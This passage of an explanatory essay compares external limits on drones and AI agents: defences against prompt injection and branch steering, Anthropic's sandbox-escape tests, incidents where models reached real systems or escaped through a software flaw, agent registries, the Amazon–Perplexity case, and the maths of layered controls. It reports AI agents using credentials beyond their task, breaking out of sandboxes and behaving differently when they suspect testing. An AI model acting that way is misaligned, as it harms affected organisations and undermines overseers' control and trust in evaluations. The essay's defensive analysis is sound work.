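The strict version also tracks implicit flows, in which data influences an action without being copied into it. For example, a program might propose one of two prepared fixes depending on whether the bug report describes the fault as urgent. Neither fix contains text from the report, so ordinary tags would not show that the stranger who wrote the report had determined the choice. Strict tracking marks both fixes as dependent on the report. The researchers caution that complete policies are much harder to define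 outside a benchmark.

Their results also give some support to internal values. Of 935 existing attacks that used injected instructions, only 0.2%, or about two, succeeded against the undefended model. With the various defences, the rates ranged from zero to 0.7%. The researchers credit the model's own training, which had left the external defences almost nothing to stop. However, these attacks were already in circulation, and an attacker who designs a new one for a particular model may do better. The planted data also shows that such training can be narrow, since a model that has learned to ignore injected instructions may still believe planted information.

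### What has followed CaMeL

The loss of useful work may not be permanent. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that RANDORI achieved near-perfect security while completing about as many tasks as an agent with no defence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, another related system that tracks data and was tested separately on AgentDojo. That paper also sets aside one of CaMeL's two awkward cases as beyond its system's policies, so the difficulty probably lies more in the task than in any one design.

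*AgentArmor* (2025) briefly describes Progent, which writes a policy for each task and updates it as tools return results. This could spare a company from writing a policy for every situation in advance. An attacker who controls one of those results might also be able to influence the policy, so the updates need protection.

CaMeL checks policies while the program runs. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to verify a plan before it starts. The company could then require the agent to run the tests before it proposes a change, and reject a plan with these steps in the wrong order. Temporal logic can also express requirements that something eventually happen, such as an answer to every bug report.

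Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case because they normally look at the screen before each move. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it predicts. Injected instructions cannot add anything to that plan, but an attacker can alter what appears on the screen so that the agent takes the wrong branch, such as one that leads to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and conclude that it needs additional defences. The attacker can only choose among existing branches, which is an improvement if none of them is dangerous.

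### Anthropic's weakened sandbox

All of these designs are meant to stop outsiders from misusing an agent. An agent may also exceed its permissions on its own when access it wasn't given would help it finish the task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested for this in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results from November 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

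The sandbox was similar in each case, so the roughly twelvefold difference must come mostly from the models. The low rates are unlikely to be due to a lack of skill. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, and in another test Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Yet the two models went outside the sandbox about equally often. The newer models seem less inclined to use an opening in the sandbox, which is a difference in internal values. It is encouraging that a developer can change this so much between models.

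Some of the improvement may appear only in tests. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

How often an agent steps outside its limits also does not show whether its motives are good or bad. In a document that covers the intermediate model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. These actions were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own. That percentage is not comparable with the sandbox rates, because Anthropic designed the sandbox scenarios to present an opening. But the finding suggests that an agent might step outside its limits to finish the job. A bug-fixing agent that finds a colleague's credential might use it for the same reason,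 and the company would still have an unauthorised release.

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports how often a model uses a way out of its sandbox when there is one. The results don't measure how well sandboxes hold, although the headline could give that impression. In a well-built sandbox, outside files and credentials are out of reach unless the model can find a flaw that the builders missed. A model that uses an available way out 39% of the time could be harmless there if it is not skilled enough to find such a flaw.

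The two kinds of protection still multiply each other's effect. If one sandbox in a hundred had an accidental opening, and models used such openings as often as they did in Anthropic's test, an agent like Mythos 5 would leave its sandbox about 390 times in 100,000 tasks, and one like Mythos 5.2 about 31 times. Halving the number of faulty sandboxes would halve both figures. The calculation leaves out repeated attempts and models that search for flaws instead of coming across them, so a more capable model could leave its sandbox more often than these figures suggest.

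### Sandboxes that were open or flawed

Sandboxes are sometimes left open by mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three tests in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth. In all four, the same outside partner had given the model a hacking exercise, with instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the connection live.

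These cases are weak evidence that the models wanted to escape, because their instructions described the systems they attacked as part of the exercise. The cases are much better evidence of a mistake by the people running the tests, who all relied on a boundary that did not exist. Trying to reach an outside website before the exercise would have revealed the problem.

A log of everything an agent does is an advisory limit, and the records did not help much at the time either. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, in which an automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious.

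A sandbox can also fail when it is set up as intended. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An outside partner also saw Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, an incident Anthropic rated as low-severity. For the company with the repository, these are failures of the operating system in the first row of the table, and a narrow credential would still prevent an escaped agent from publishing.

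An agent can exceed the scope of its task without breaking through a technical boundary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is.

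All these tests involved hacking tasks, and Anthropic's models ran without the safeguards that normally restrict such work. The rates are therefore weak evidence about an agent that fixes bugs. The configuration error is relevant beyond these tests, because any company could make the same one with a repository.

### Government guidance, and where one company's control ends

The report by Reid and colleagues, which the Australian government funded, gives practical guidance to organisations that use agents. It creates no legal duties and does not commit the government to any policy. Its main advice is to work out who governs the agents that will interact, because this determines which controls are available.

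Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent in a system, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge. The bug-fixing agent starts in the first and simplest situation. The company owns the sandbox, issues the credential and employs the reviewer, so it can change any of them on its own authority. Even then, Reid and colleagues do not consider controlling a single agent a solved problem.

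If the company's agent begins to accept fixes from a supplier's agent, or to discuss bugs with customers' agents, the company can still restrict what its own agent does with their messages. But it cannot sandbox those other agents, limit how long their credentials last or read their logs, and it may not know who is responsible for them.

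## Identity and registries for AI agents

When a company deals with another organisation's agent and the agent causes harm, the company needs to know whose agent it was before it can complain, claim compensation or refuse further business. Reid and colleagues say their recommended controls depend on infrastructure that is still missing, including agent identity standards. Other researchers have proposed ways to fill that gap, including registries that would do for AI agents roughly what the FAA's registry does for drones.

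### Infrastructure outside the agent

Chan and colleagues made a broad proposal in January 2025 for what they call agent infrastructure. They mean technical systems and shared protocols that lie outside agents and influence how agents interact with the world. These would have three functions:

| Function | Proposed tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing actions | Identity binding, certification, agent IDs | An agent's phone call carries a tag linking it to the person who controls the agent |
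| Shaping interactions | Agent channels, oversight layers, communication protocols, commitment devices | A website gives agents a separate entrance and closes it if malicious text starts spreading between agents |
| Detecting and remedying harm | Incident reports, rollbacks | An agent reports another agent that tried to hijack it |

Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or company. Certification backs up a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can include its certificates and the identity of whoever is responsible for it.

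Chan and colleagues think that changing an agent's behaviour, for example through training, is useful but insufficient. They compare it to driver training, which makes roads safer but does not remove the need for traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Developers still struggle to make agents resist deliberate attacks, so a company may want other assurance before relying on an agent. Training also cannot determine how agents from different developers will interact, and a malicious user may choose an agent without safeguards.

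Infrastructure can also encourage better behaviour. Browsers warn people about websites that lack a secure connection, which gives website owners a reason to add one. Similarly, a certification system could warn agents against dealing with others that lack certain safeguards.

Incident reports would help with agents that people run on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor them. The people and agents that deal with such an agent may be the only ones who see what it does. But if the agent is anonymous, their reports may contain little that an investigator can use.

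Chan and colleagues describe agent infrastructure as a platform for policies and norms, not a complete solution. For example, knowing who controls an agent does not settle who should pay for the harm it causes. Many of the tools also need wide adoption, since an ID is useful only if other parties can recognise it.

### How the Agent Name Service works

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) describes a registry for AI agents modelled on the Domain Name System, which converts website names into network addresses. A company could use the registry to let other companies' agents find its translation agent, for example.

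1. Acme applies. It creates a private key and a matching public key. It sends the public key to the registry's operators along with the agent's details. The agent's name in the registry combines its communication protocol, its own identifier, its main capability, its provider and its version.
2. A registration authority validates the application. It checks that Acme is a legitimate organisation and that the agent meets the registry's policies, either automatically or with a human reviewer.
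3. A certificate authority issues a certificate, a signed document that ties the public key to the agent's name and provider. The registry stores it with the agent's other details.
4. Another company's agent looks up the translator. The service finds the newest compatible version, checks the signature on its record and confirms that the certificate is valid. It then returns the translator's address, and the two agents communicate directly.
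5. Acme renews the registration before it expires. The registration authority checks again that the agent complies with its policies, and the certificate authority issues a new certificate.
6. The operators revoke the certificate if there is a serious problem, such as the theft of the private key. Other agents can discover this from a published list or by asking an online service.

An agent can keep sending requests to a revoked agent until it checks the registry again. To save time, it can store the result of a lookup for a period that the registry sets, with a recommended default of five minutes. With that default, an agent that sends ten requests a second and does not separately check the certificate could send 3,000 requests to a revoked agent before its next lookup.

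Huang and colleagues provided a link to code but left the work of building and evaluating a working prototype for later. They therefore analysed likely attacks on the system but did not measure how well it resists them.

Like the American drone registry, ANS by itself is only an advisory limit. It becomes part of a blocking limit when websites and other agents reject agents without a valid certificate.

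### What a certificate proves

A valid signature and the certificate together prove that a message's sender holds the key that the certificate authority linked to Acme's translator agent. A standard Remote ID message doesn't include this kind of proof.

But a certificate does not show what an agent will do next. A certified translation agent might mistranslate a contract, leak it, or follow an instruction that a stranger hid in the text. It could also send false information in an authentic message, as a drone can.

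Huang and colleagues recognise this problem and make the requesting agent responsible for checking the other agent before every interaction. It should verify the signature, confirm that the other agent can do what it needs and perhaps try some sample tasks. The registry can also test agents. If an agent claims to classify the mood of a text, the registry could send it a passage whose mood is known and check its answer.

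One correct answer would be weak evidence, because an agent guessing between positive, negative and neutral would be right a third of the time. It would get five in a row right only once in 243 attempts. But even a perfect score shows only that the agent can do the task, because an agent that recognised the tests could pass them all and behave differently with real customers.

The certificates that Chan and colleagues propose could cover properties besides identity, such as how much human oversight an agent has or whether it deletes sensitive information after use. They admit that some of these properties may be impossible to verify, in which case a certificate would give a false sense of security. Certifiers may also do a poor job, as in their example of TRUSTe (later TrustARC), which certified websites' privacy practices but often carried out no checks. Easily obtained certificates are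 most attractive to those who could not earn trust any other way, and according to one study they cite, the certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### Showing on whose behalf an agent acts

Acme's certificate identifies the company that provides the translator, but not the customer using it. To identify the customer, the agent needs proof of delegation, which shows that a particular person or organisation has authorised it to act for them.

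The crudest way to give an agent access to a website is for the user to share their password with it. The website then cannot distinguish the agent from the user. It cannot give the agent fewer permissions or block it without blocking the user, and its records will show the agent's actions as the user's.

A better method is for the user to log in and approve limited access. The website then gives the agent its own token, which can name both the user and the agent, list what the agent may do and set an expiry date. For example, a customer might authorise an agent to spend up to $50 on printer paper by Friday. The shop can then refuse a $60 order, or any order on Saturday, regardless of the agent's instructions.

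Agents can also delegate to other agents. If the shopping agent asks a second agent to compare prices, it should pass on permission to search but not to buy. Each agent in the chain should have no more authority than the one before it, and the record should lead back to the customer. Chan and colleagues point out that OAuth tokens, a common way of granting access to online accounts, work for only one service at a time, so they cannot link an agent's activity across several websites or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

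Delegation shows that the customer gave permission, but not that the agent is using it as the customer intended. If the agent spends $50 on the wrong paper, the order will pass every check.

### Why an agent would identify itself

Websites can refuse visitors that do not identify themselves, so they could make identification a condition of entry and give agent developers a strong reason to comply. Open airspace has no equivalent barrier to drones that do not broadcast Remote ID.

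An agent that does not identify itself is hard to recognise, because human visitors have no agent ID either and an agent that uses an ordinary browser can look like a person. Chan and colleagues consider CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines, unreliable. They suggest that websites could also look for visitors who click faster than people usually do, but an agent can slow down. Requiring every visitor to prove they are human or present an agent ID would work better, but it would inconvenience people who have done nothing wrong and might reveal who they are.

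Agents also have little reason to identify themselves if websites use identification mainly to keep them out. Suppose a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself, and detects and blocks 60% of those that don't. An agent that hides its identity will get in on 400 of 1,000 visits, while one that identifies itself will never get in. To encourage identification, the shop has to get better at detecting hidden agents or offer something useful to those that identify themselves.

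Chan and colleagues propose the second approach. An agent channel could be faster, simpler to use and less restrictive than pages built for people. They warn that the opportunity might not last, because agents will need a separate channel less as they get better at using ordinary websites.

Many websites currently rely on robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated programs should not load. The file is advisory, so a program that ignores it can still load those pages unless the server blocks the program separately. A developer might also argue that robots.txt is meant for programs that collect pages in bulk, not for an assistant that opens one page at its user's request.

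Compliance with robots.txt is hard to measure because a website's records reliably identify only the programs that give their real names. If 700 of 1,000 automated visits came from programs that named themselves, and 630 of those visits obeyed the file, the measured compliance rate would be 90%. If the other 300 visits came from disguised programs that all ignored the file, the true rate would be 63%. The Remote ID receivers similarly missed drones that did not broadcast their identity.

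### Amazon and Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows why a developer might not want its agent to identify itself. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not have permission to use the store. A distinctive user-agent string, the label that browsing software sends to a website, would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, but Perplexity declined to use one.

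Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop, finding strong evidence that its Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later, before it took effect (17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

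On 4 August, the appeals court cancelled the order because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's, so the court held that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help.

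The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including for its claim that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place.

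The ruling was a preliminary judgment about two anti-hacking laws, so it does not establish a general right to send agents anywhere. It left open claims based on contract or other legal wrongs. The court also said the result could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates more directly with a website's servers. Cooley concludes that agents carry more legal risk if they do not go through the user's computer. Developers therefore have a reason to run agents through the user's computer, which makes them harder for a website to distinguish from its human customer.

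Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon relied on contract law instead of hacking law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling still stood, so Perplexity's assistant could continue to shop on Amazon while the case proceeded.

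Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions of use that customers had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant could use stored passwords without seeing them.

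The Muse case shows that a website can recognise and refuse at least some agents that do not identify themselves, though it does not show how many Amazon missed. Identification alone would not have resolved the dispute, because Amazon wanted the right to decide whether Muse could use the store at all.

### One registration, many copies

An aircraft can be in only one place at a time. Building another takes materials and work, and the second can have its own serial number. An agent is software, so its owner can copy it in seconds, change it overnight and run thousands of copies at once.

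Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent from an agent instance, a running copy that serves a particular user and has its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same agent may behave differently and deserve different treatment. If a stranger hijacks one instance of Acme's translator with hidden instructions, the others may still be safe.

Suppose Acme runs 500 instances of its translator at a time with one shared certificate. Other companies can tell they are dealing with Acme's translator, but not which instance. ANS's audit system bases an agent's identifier on its public key, so all 500 would have the same identifier. Revoking the certificate to stop a hijacked instance would also cut off the other 499.

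Acme could instead get a certificate for each instance. But if each lasts ten minutes and Acme immediately replaces it, the registry would have to issue 72,000 certificates a day for this one product, too many for human reviewers to check. As a compromise, the registry could certify Acme once and let it issue short-lived credentials to its instances. Other companies would then depend on Acme to keep accurate records and to stop the right instance when something goes wrong.

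Copying also makes theft harder to notice. A thief who copies the agent's software can pass as Acme only by copying its private key too. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping keys in specially protected hardware, so that copying the software does not automatically copy the key.

An agent can also change after it is registered. Its certificate includes a version number, but Acme could give the agent new instructions, more memory or another tool without changing that number. The registry's record of what the agent can do would then be out of date, even though the provider listed was still correct. Chan and colleagues leave open when such changes should cause a certificate to lapse, and note that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become less reliable the longer it runs.

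### The legal attribution gap

Even a perfect record of which instance did what would leave some legal questions open. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call this the legal attribution gap. They argue that existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and is technically authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. The gap also affects benefits, such as ownership of the data or other valuable things an agent produces.

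Suppose a supplier's agent agrees to sell 10,000 machine parts below cost. The agent's certificate shows that it belongs to the supplier, and its token shows that an employee authorised it to negotiate. But neither shows whether the employee had the power to approve such a large sale, or whether the supplier has to honour it.

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which an independent registry would tie each AI system to at least one identified person or organisation. Machine-readable legal terms would govern the AI system, and software would check its actions against them as it worked. A "legal kill switch" could withdraw the authority that the responsible person had given the agent. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

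Existing law can sometimes assign responsibility without such a system. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Attribution was easy in that case because the chatbot was on the airline's own website. Tracing responsibility through several companies' agents would be much harder, especially if one of the agents was anonymous.

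The Amazon case shows that the difficulty is partly legal. Everyone knew which company had made the assistant and how it worked, yet the district court and the appeals court disagreed about whether Perplexity or its users had accessed Amazon. Better identification would not have settled that question. A legal registry could help by requiring the parties to agree in advance on who is responsible, but courts would still have to interpret their agreement when something unexpected happened.

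The proposal also has trouble with agents outside the system, a limit Blycha and colleagues acknowledge. They cite Anthropic research from October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Such a copy might have no owner willing to register it. Other parties could refuse to deal with it if they could recognise it, but the registry would not identify anyone to hold responsible.

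### Privacy and control of the registry

Linking agents to the people who use them could reveal a lot about those people. A person might use an agent to research an illness, look for another job or contact a journalist about an employer's misconduct. Chan and colleagues warn that a loss of anonymity could threaten people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. The researchers do not think every use of an agent should require an identity.

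One safeguard is for a trusted intermediary to hold the user's identity and disclose it only under set conditions, as internet providers can do in criminal investigations. A credential could also show that a real person is responsible for an agent without revealing who. But an intermediary's records would be a valuable target for thieves, and the conditions for disclosure can change, as they did for Remote ID.

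Searching a registry can also reveal sensitive information. If a company's agent repeatedly looks for agents that specialise in mergers, the registry's operator could guess what the company is planning. Huang and colleagues suggest sending searches through relays that hide who is searching, or using cryptography that lets the registry return results without the operator learning what was searched for. According to Chan and colleagues, IDs create a further risk, because an attacker who learns which websites an agent often visits could plant malicious instructions there.

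A widely used registry would also give its operator power over who can do business. If most websites refused unregistered agents, a developer could lose most of its customers when the operator rejected its application or revoked its certificate. ANS would need rules for allocating names and settling disputes, but Huang and colleagues leave the details to later work. They also consider several independent registries that recognise each other's certificates, which would spread the power but require the operators to agree on whom to trust.

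Large companies could use incompatible systems to protect themselves from competition. Chan and colleagues cite a restaurant that cannot transfer its Yelp profile to Google. A dominant AI developer could likewise refuse to recognise the IDs or reputations of rival agents. Websites could also use IDs to turn away agents that steer customers to cheaper shops. Amazon argues that outside shopping agents should respect a store's decision about whether to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. This is reasonable for a small restaurant, but it gives a very large store considerable power over which assistants people can use.

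Mistakes in the design could be hard to correct once many companies depend on it. Chan and colleagues point to the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. The protocol does not verify these routes, so any network can advertise a false one. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally made the site unreachable worldwide. A more secure version of the protocol exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because each gains little until many others have switched.

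## What the cases share and where they differ

Eight external limits on drones and AI agents can be compared by four questions:

| Limit | Does it block or advise? | What data does it trust? | Who can switch it off? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US registration and Remote ID | Advises | The identity and position that the drone broadcasts | The pilot, by disabling the transmitter or never registering | Police look for the pilot, if somebody received the signal |
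| DJI's US geofence, until January 2025 | Blocked, though pilots could unlock some zones | The drone's satellite position and a stored map | DJI, or a pilot who altered the drone | The drone landed, if its software registered the breach |
| LAANC flight permissions | Advises | The place, height and time that the pilot enters | The pilot, by not asking | Usually nothing, because few people notice |
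| China's activation lock | Blocks | The registry's answer | A home builder who leaves it out, or an owner who alters the software | A fine, if police find the owner |
| Beijing's ban on private drones | Advises, until police find the drone | What officers find in cars and at checkpoints | The city government | Confiscation and sometimes a fine |
| World Cup drone teams | Flight restrictions advise; taking over a drone blocks | The radio signals that the drone emits | The authorities | Seizure, a citation or prosecution |
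| Sandbox and narrow credential for an AI agent | Blocks | The settings of the sandbox and the server | The company that runs the agent | Logs may reveal it, and the company can undo some changes |
| Registry of AI agents | Advises, unless websites refuse unregistered agents | Certificates and the provider's description of its agent | The registry's operator, or a website that stops checking | The operator can revoke the certificate |

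The limits hardest to evade are those the agent cannot switch off. A pilot can skip the LAANC request but cannot disable a counter-drone team's equipment, and an AI agent cannot edit the server that checks its credential. But these limits last only as long as whoever controls them chooses to keep them, and DJI chose to stop enforcing its geofences.

Strong limits also tend to apply narrowly, such as to one stadium or one company's repository, while most limits that cover a whole country are only advisory. DJI's geofence and China's lock are exceptions, because a manufacturer can install the same software on millions of drones, though that software is then in the pilots' possession.

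All eight check something like a position, a name or a credential instead of what the agent is trying to achieve, which is harder to observe. So a registered drone can still carry drugs into a prison, and an AI agent with a valid credential can still leak a password.

### Does an agent always find another route?

A common argument against relying on external limits alone is that they will eventually fail. Its premises are that an agent with a goal looks for any open route to it, that designers block only the routes they foresee, and that a more capable agent finds more of the routes they missed.

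*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, explains why blocking one route may achieve little. Suppose an AI built to make people happy settles on giving them heroin, and its developers add a penalty for heroin. The AI then picks the drug or trick most like heroin that doesn't trigger the penalty, and the developers have to add another penalty.

According to the article, this is to be expected only when the AI is searching for whatever achieves its goal, the setting is too complicated for anyone to list every near-equivalent of the forbidden act, and the developers cannot define exactly what they value. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, anyone can check the eight squares around the centre and confirm that none works almost like it.

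The heroin penalty changes what the AI prefers because it is part of the AI's goals, whereas an external limit blocks an action without changing the preference. The reasoning still applies when the limit is a list of forbidden actions, since the list may omit a close substitute. But the substitute may be harmless. A pilot who wants a close-up of a runway might hover outside the closed zone and use a zoom lens, which gets the picture without endangering airliners. Designers can therefore make a limit easier to obey by leaving an acceptable way to reach the same goal.

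How hard an agent looks for an open route depends partly on its values, as the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox tests suggests.

The claim that designers block only what they foresee is true of lists of forbidden actions, but not of lists of permitted actions, which block anything unforeseen by default. DJI's map was a list of the first kind, marking closed areas in an otherwise open sky, whereas a narrow credential allows two or three actions and refuses the rest. *Nearest unblocked strategy* itself recommends listing permitted actions.

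A list of permitted actions can also fail, because an action on it may do more than the designer realised. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier in which someone gives an AI all the world's laws and financial information and tells it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects the AI to find new ways to exploit the rules, some beyond human understanding, even though every trade might be of a permitted kind.

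A more capable agent is better at finding flaws. OpenAI's models, for example, escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw. But no agent, however skilled, can exploit a flaw that does not exist, just as no player can beat a perfect opponent at tic-tac-toe. This is why Anderson required the component making the checks to be small enough to verify. A more capable agent may also be better at persuading the people around it, and nobody can verify a human reviewer exhaustively.

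The argument is therefore strong against lists of forbidden actions in complicated settings and against limits that depend on someone's judgment, but it does not show that every limit must fail.

### When the needed key is missing

Some limits close a whole class of routes at once. Suppose customers' computers install a software update only if it has a valid digital signature, and the company keeps the signing key on a device with no connection to the agent's sandbox. This works even if the agent is capable and disobedient, because it can't reach the key it would need to sign an update.

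An agent could try to guess the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying half of them at a trillion guesses a second would take about five billion billion years. An agent a thousand times faster would still need about five million billion years. Greater capability helps very little unless the agent finds a mathematical weakness in the signature scheme or a flaw in the software that checks signatures.

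Drones have a physical equivalent. A drone inside a netted enclosure cannot reach a runway, whoever wrote its software and whatever its pilot wants.

But withholding the key blocks only the actions that require it. The agent might still hide a harmful change in code that an employee later signs, or trick an automatic signing service into signing it. It could also leak customer data or do other harm without publishing anything. The designer has to work out which harms depend on the key.

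The method also makes an agent less useful. A company that wants its agent to publish updates by itself has to let it use a key, and then needs some other protection. Such access is easier to avoid for an agent with one narrow job than for an assistant that reads its user's email, spends their money and signs their documents.

### Repeated attempts and stacked layers

How soon a limit fails depends on how many attempts the agent gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

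1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.001, a limit that looks very reliable in a single test will probably fail within a thousand attempts. The result is quite different if what is uncertain is whether an opening exists at all. Suppose one system in a thousand has an opening that any attempt would find, and the others have none.

| Attempts on one system | Each attempt has an independent 0.001 chance | One system in 1,000 has an opening |
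|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |

A tired human reviewer is closer to the middle column, because a proposal that fails today might pass tomorrow, while a missing key is closer to the right-hand column. Most software probably falls between them, since an agent may need several tries to find a flaw that was there all along. The right-hand column is less reassuring for society than for one company, because if 1,000 companies each run such a system, we should expect about one of them to have the opening.

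An agent that learns from its failures will do better than the formula predicts. One that gets caught will do worse. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 5% chance that someone notices and shuts the agent down for good. Its chance of ever succeeding, even with no other cap on attempts, is then

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

If the chance of getting caught is only 1% per failure, the figure rises to about 9%. An advisory limit such as a log can therefore make a blocking limit much stronger if somebody acts on the log in time. DJI's geofence helped police in a similar way when pilots stood restarting drones that would not take off.

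Designers can also stack limits. Three independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that in 2% of cases a shared flaw defeats all three. The share that gets through is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%

That is 21 times as many. A fourth, otherwise independent layer with the same flaw would reduce the total only to about 2.0%, whereas halving the shared flaw would reduce it to 1.1%. A designer should therefore look for what the existing layers have in common instead of adding more.

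Geofences and Remote ID both usually rely on the drone's satellite receiver, so one false signal can give both the wrong position. A sandbox, a network filter and a credential server likewise share a weakness if one administrator account can change all three.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with a more extreme example. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if the failures were perfectly correlated, and nine of the ten would then add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of training or designing safe AI against seven possible causes of failure, and tentatively concluded that the approaches shared many of these causes.

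Their analysis leaves out monitoring and other external controls, but they consider these promising additions because they work so differently from the methods it covers. This is a good reason to combine limits with values, since a failure in one, such as a misconfigured sandbox or bad training, does not cause the other to fail.

The two can still fail together. One shared cause that Dung and Mai identify is a developer's unwillingness to accept a "safety tax", the performance or money given up for safety. A company in a hurry might cut back on safety training and loosen the sandbox at the same time.

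### If nobody can verify an agent's values

The opposite argument is that an AI agent's values are hard to know, and if nobody can verify them, people must rely on external limits instead.

The premise has good support. In the law review article *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) write that the best current training methods do not strongly guarantee that an advanced agent will behave as intended. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) cites research in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour to pass.

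Even honest testing can show only that an agent's failure rate is probably below some limit. If an agent behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. At exactly that rate, it would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000 tasks. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use, an assumption that fails if the agent can tell the two apart.

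Some limits are easier to verify than an agent's values. A company can find out in a minute whether its sandbox can reach an outside website, and testing the network doesn't change how it behaves. But someone has to run the test, as the live connection in Anthropic's hacking exercises showed. Other limits are about as hard to verify as values, since nobody can show that a large operating system has no exploitable flaws.

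Unverified values can still be useful. A company should not count on a model's good test results, but it should consider them when choosing a model.

The larger difficulty is that limits do little to prevent harm that an agent can do with its legitimate access. An operator's own limits also offer no protection when the operator wants to do harm, because the operator can widen the sandbox, issue a broader credential or personally approve the harmful action. Protection then has to come from limits that someone else controls, or from an agent that refuses.

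### How far the drone record applies to AI agents

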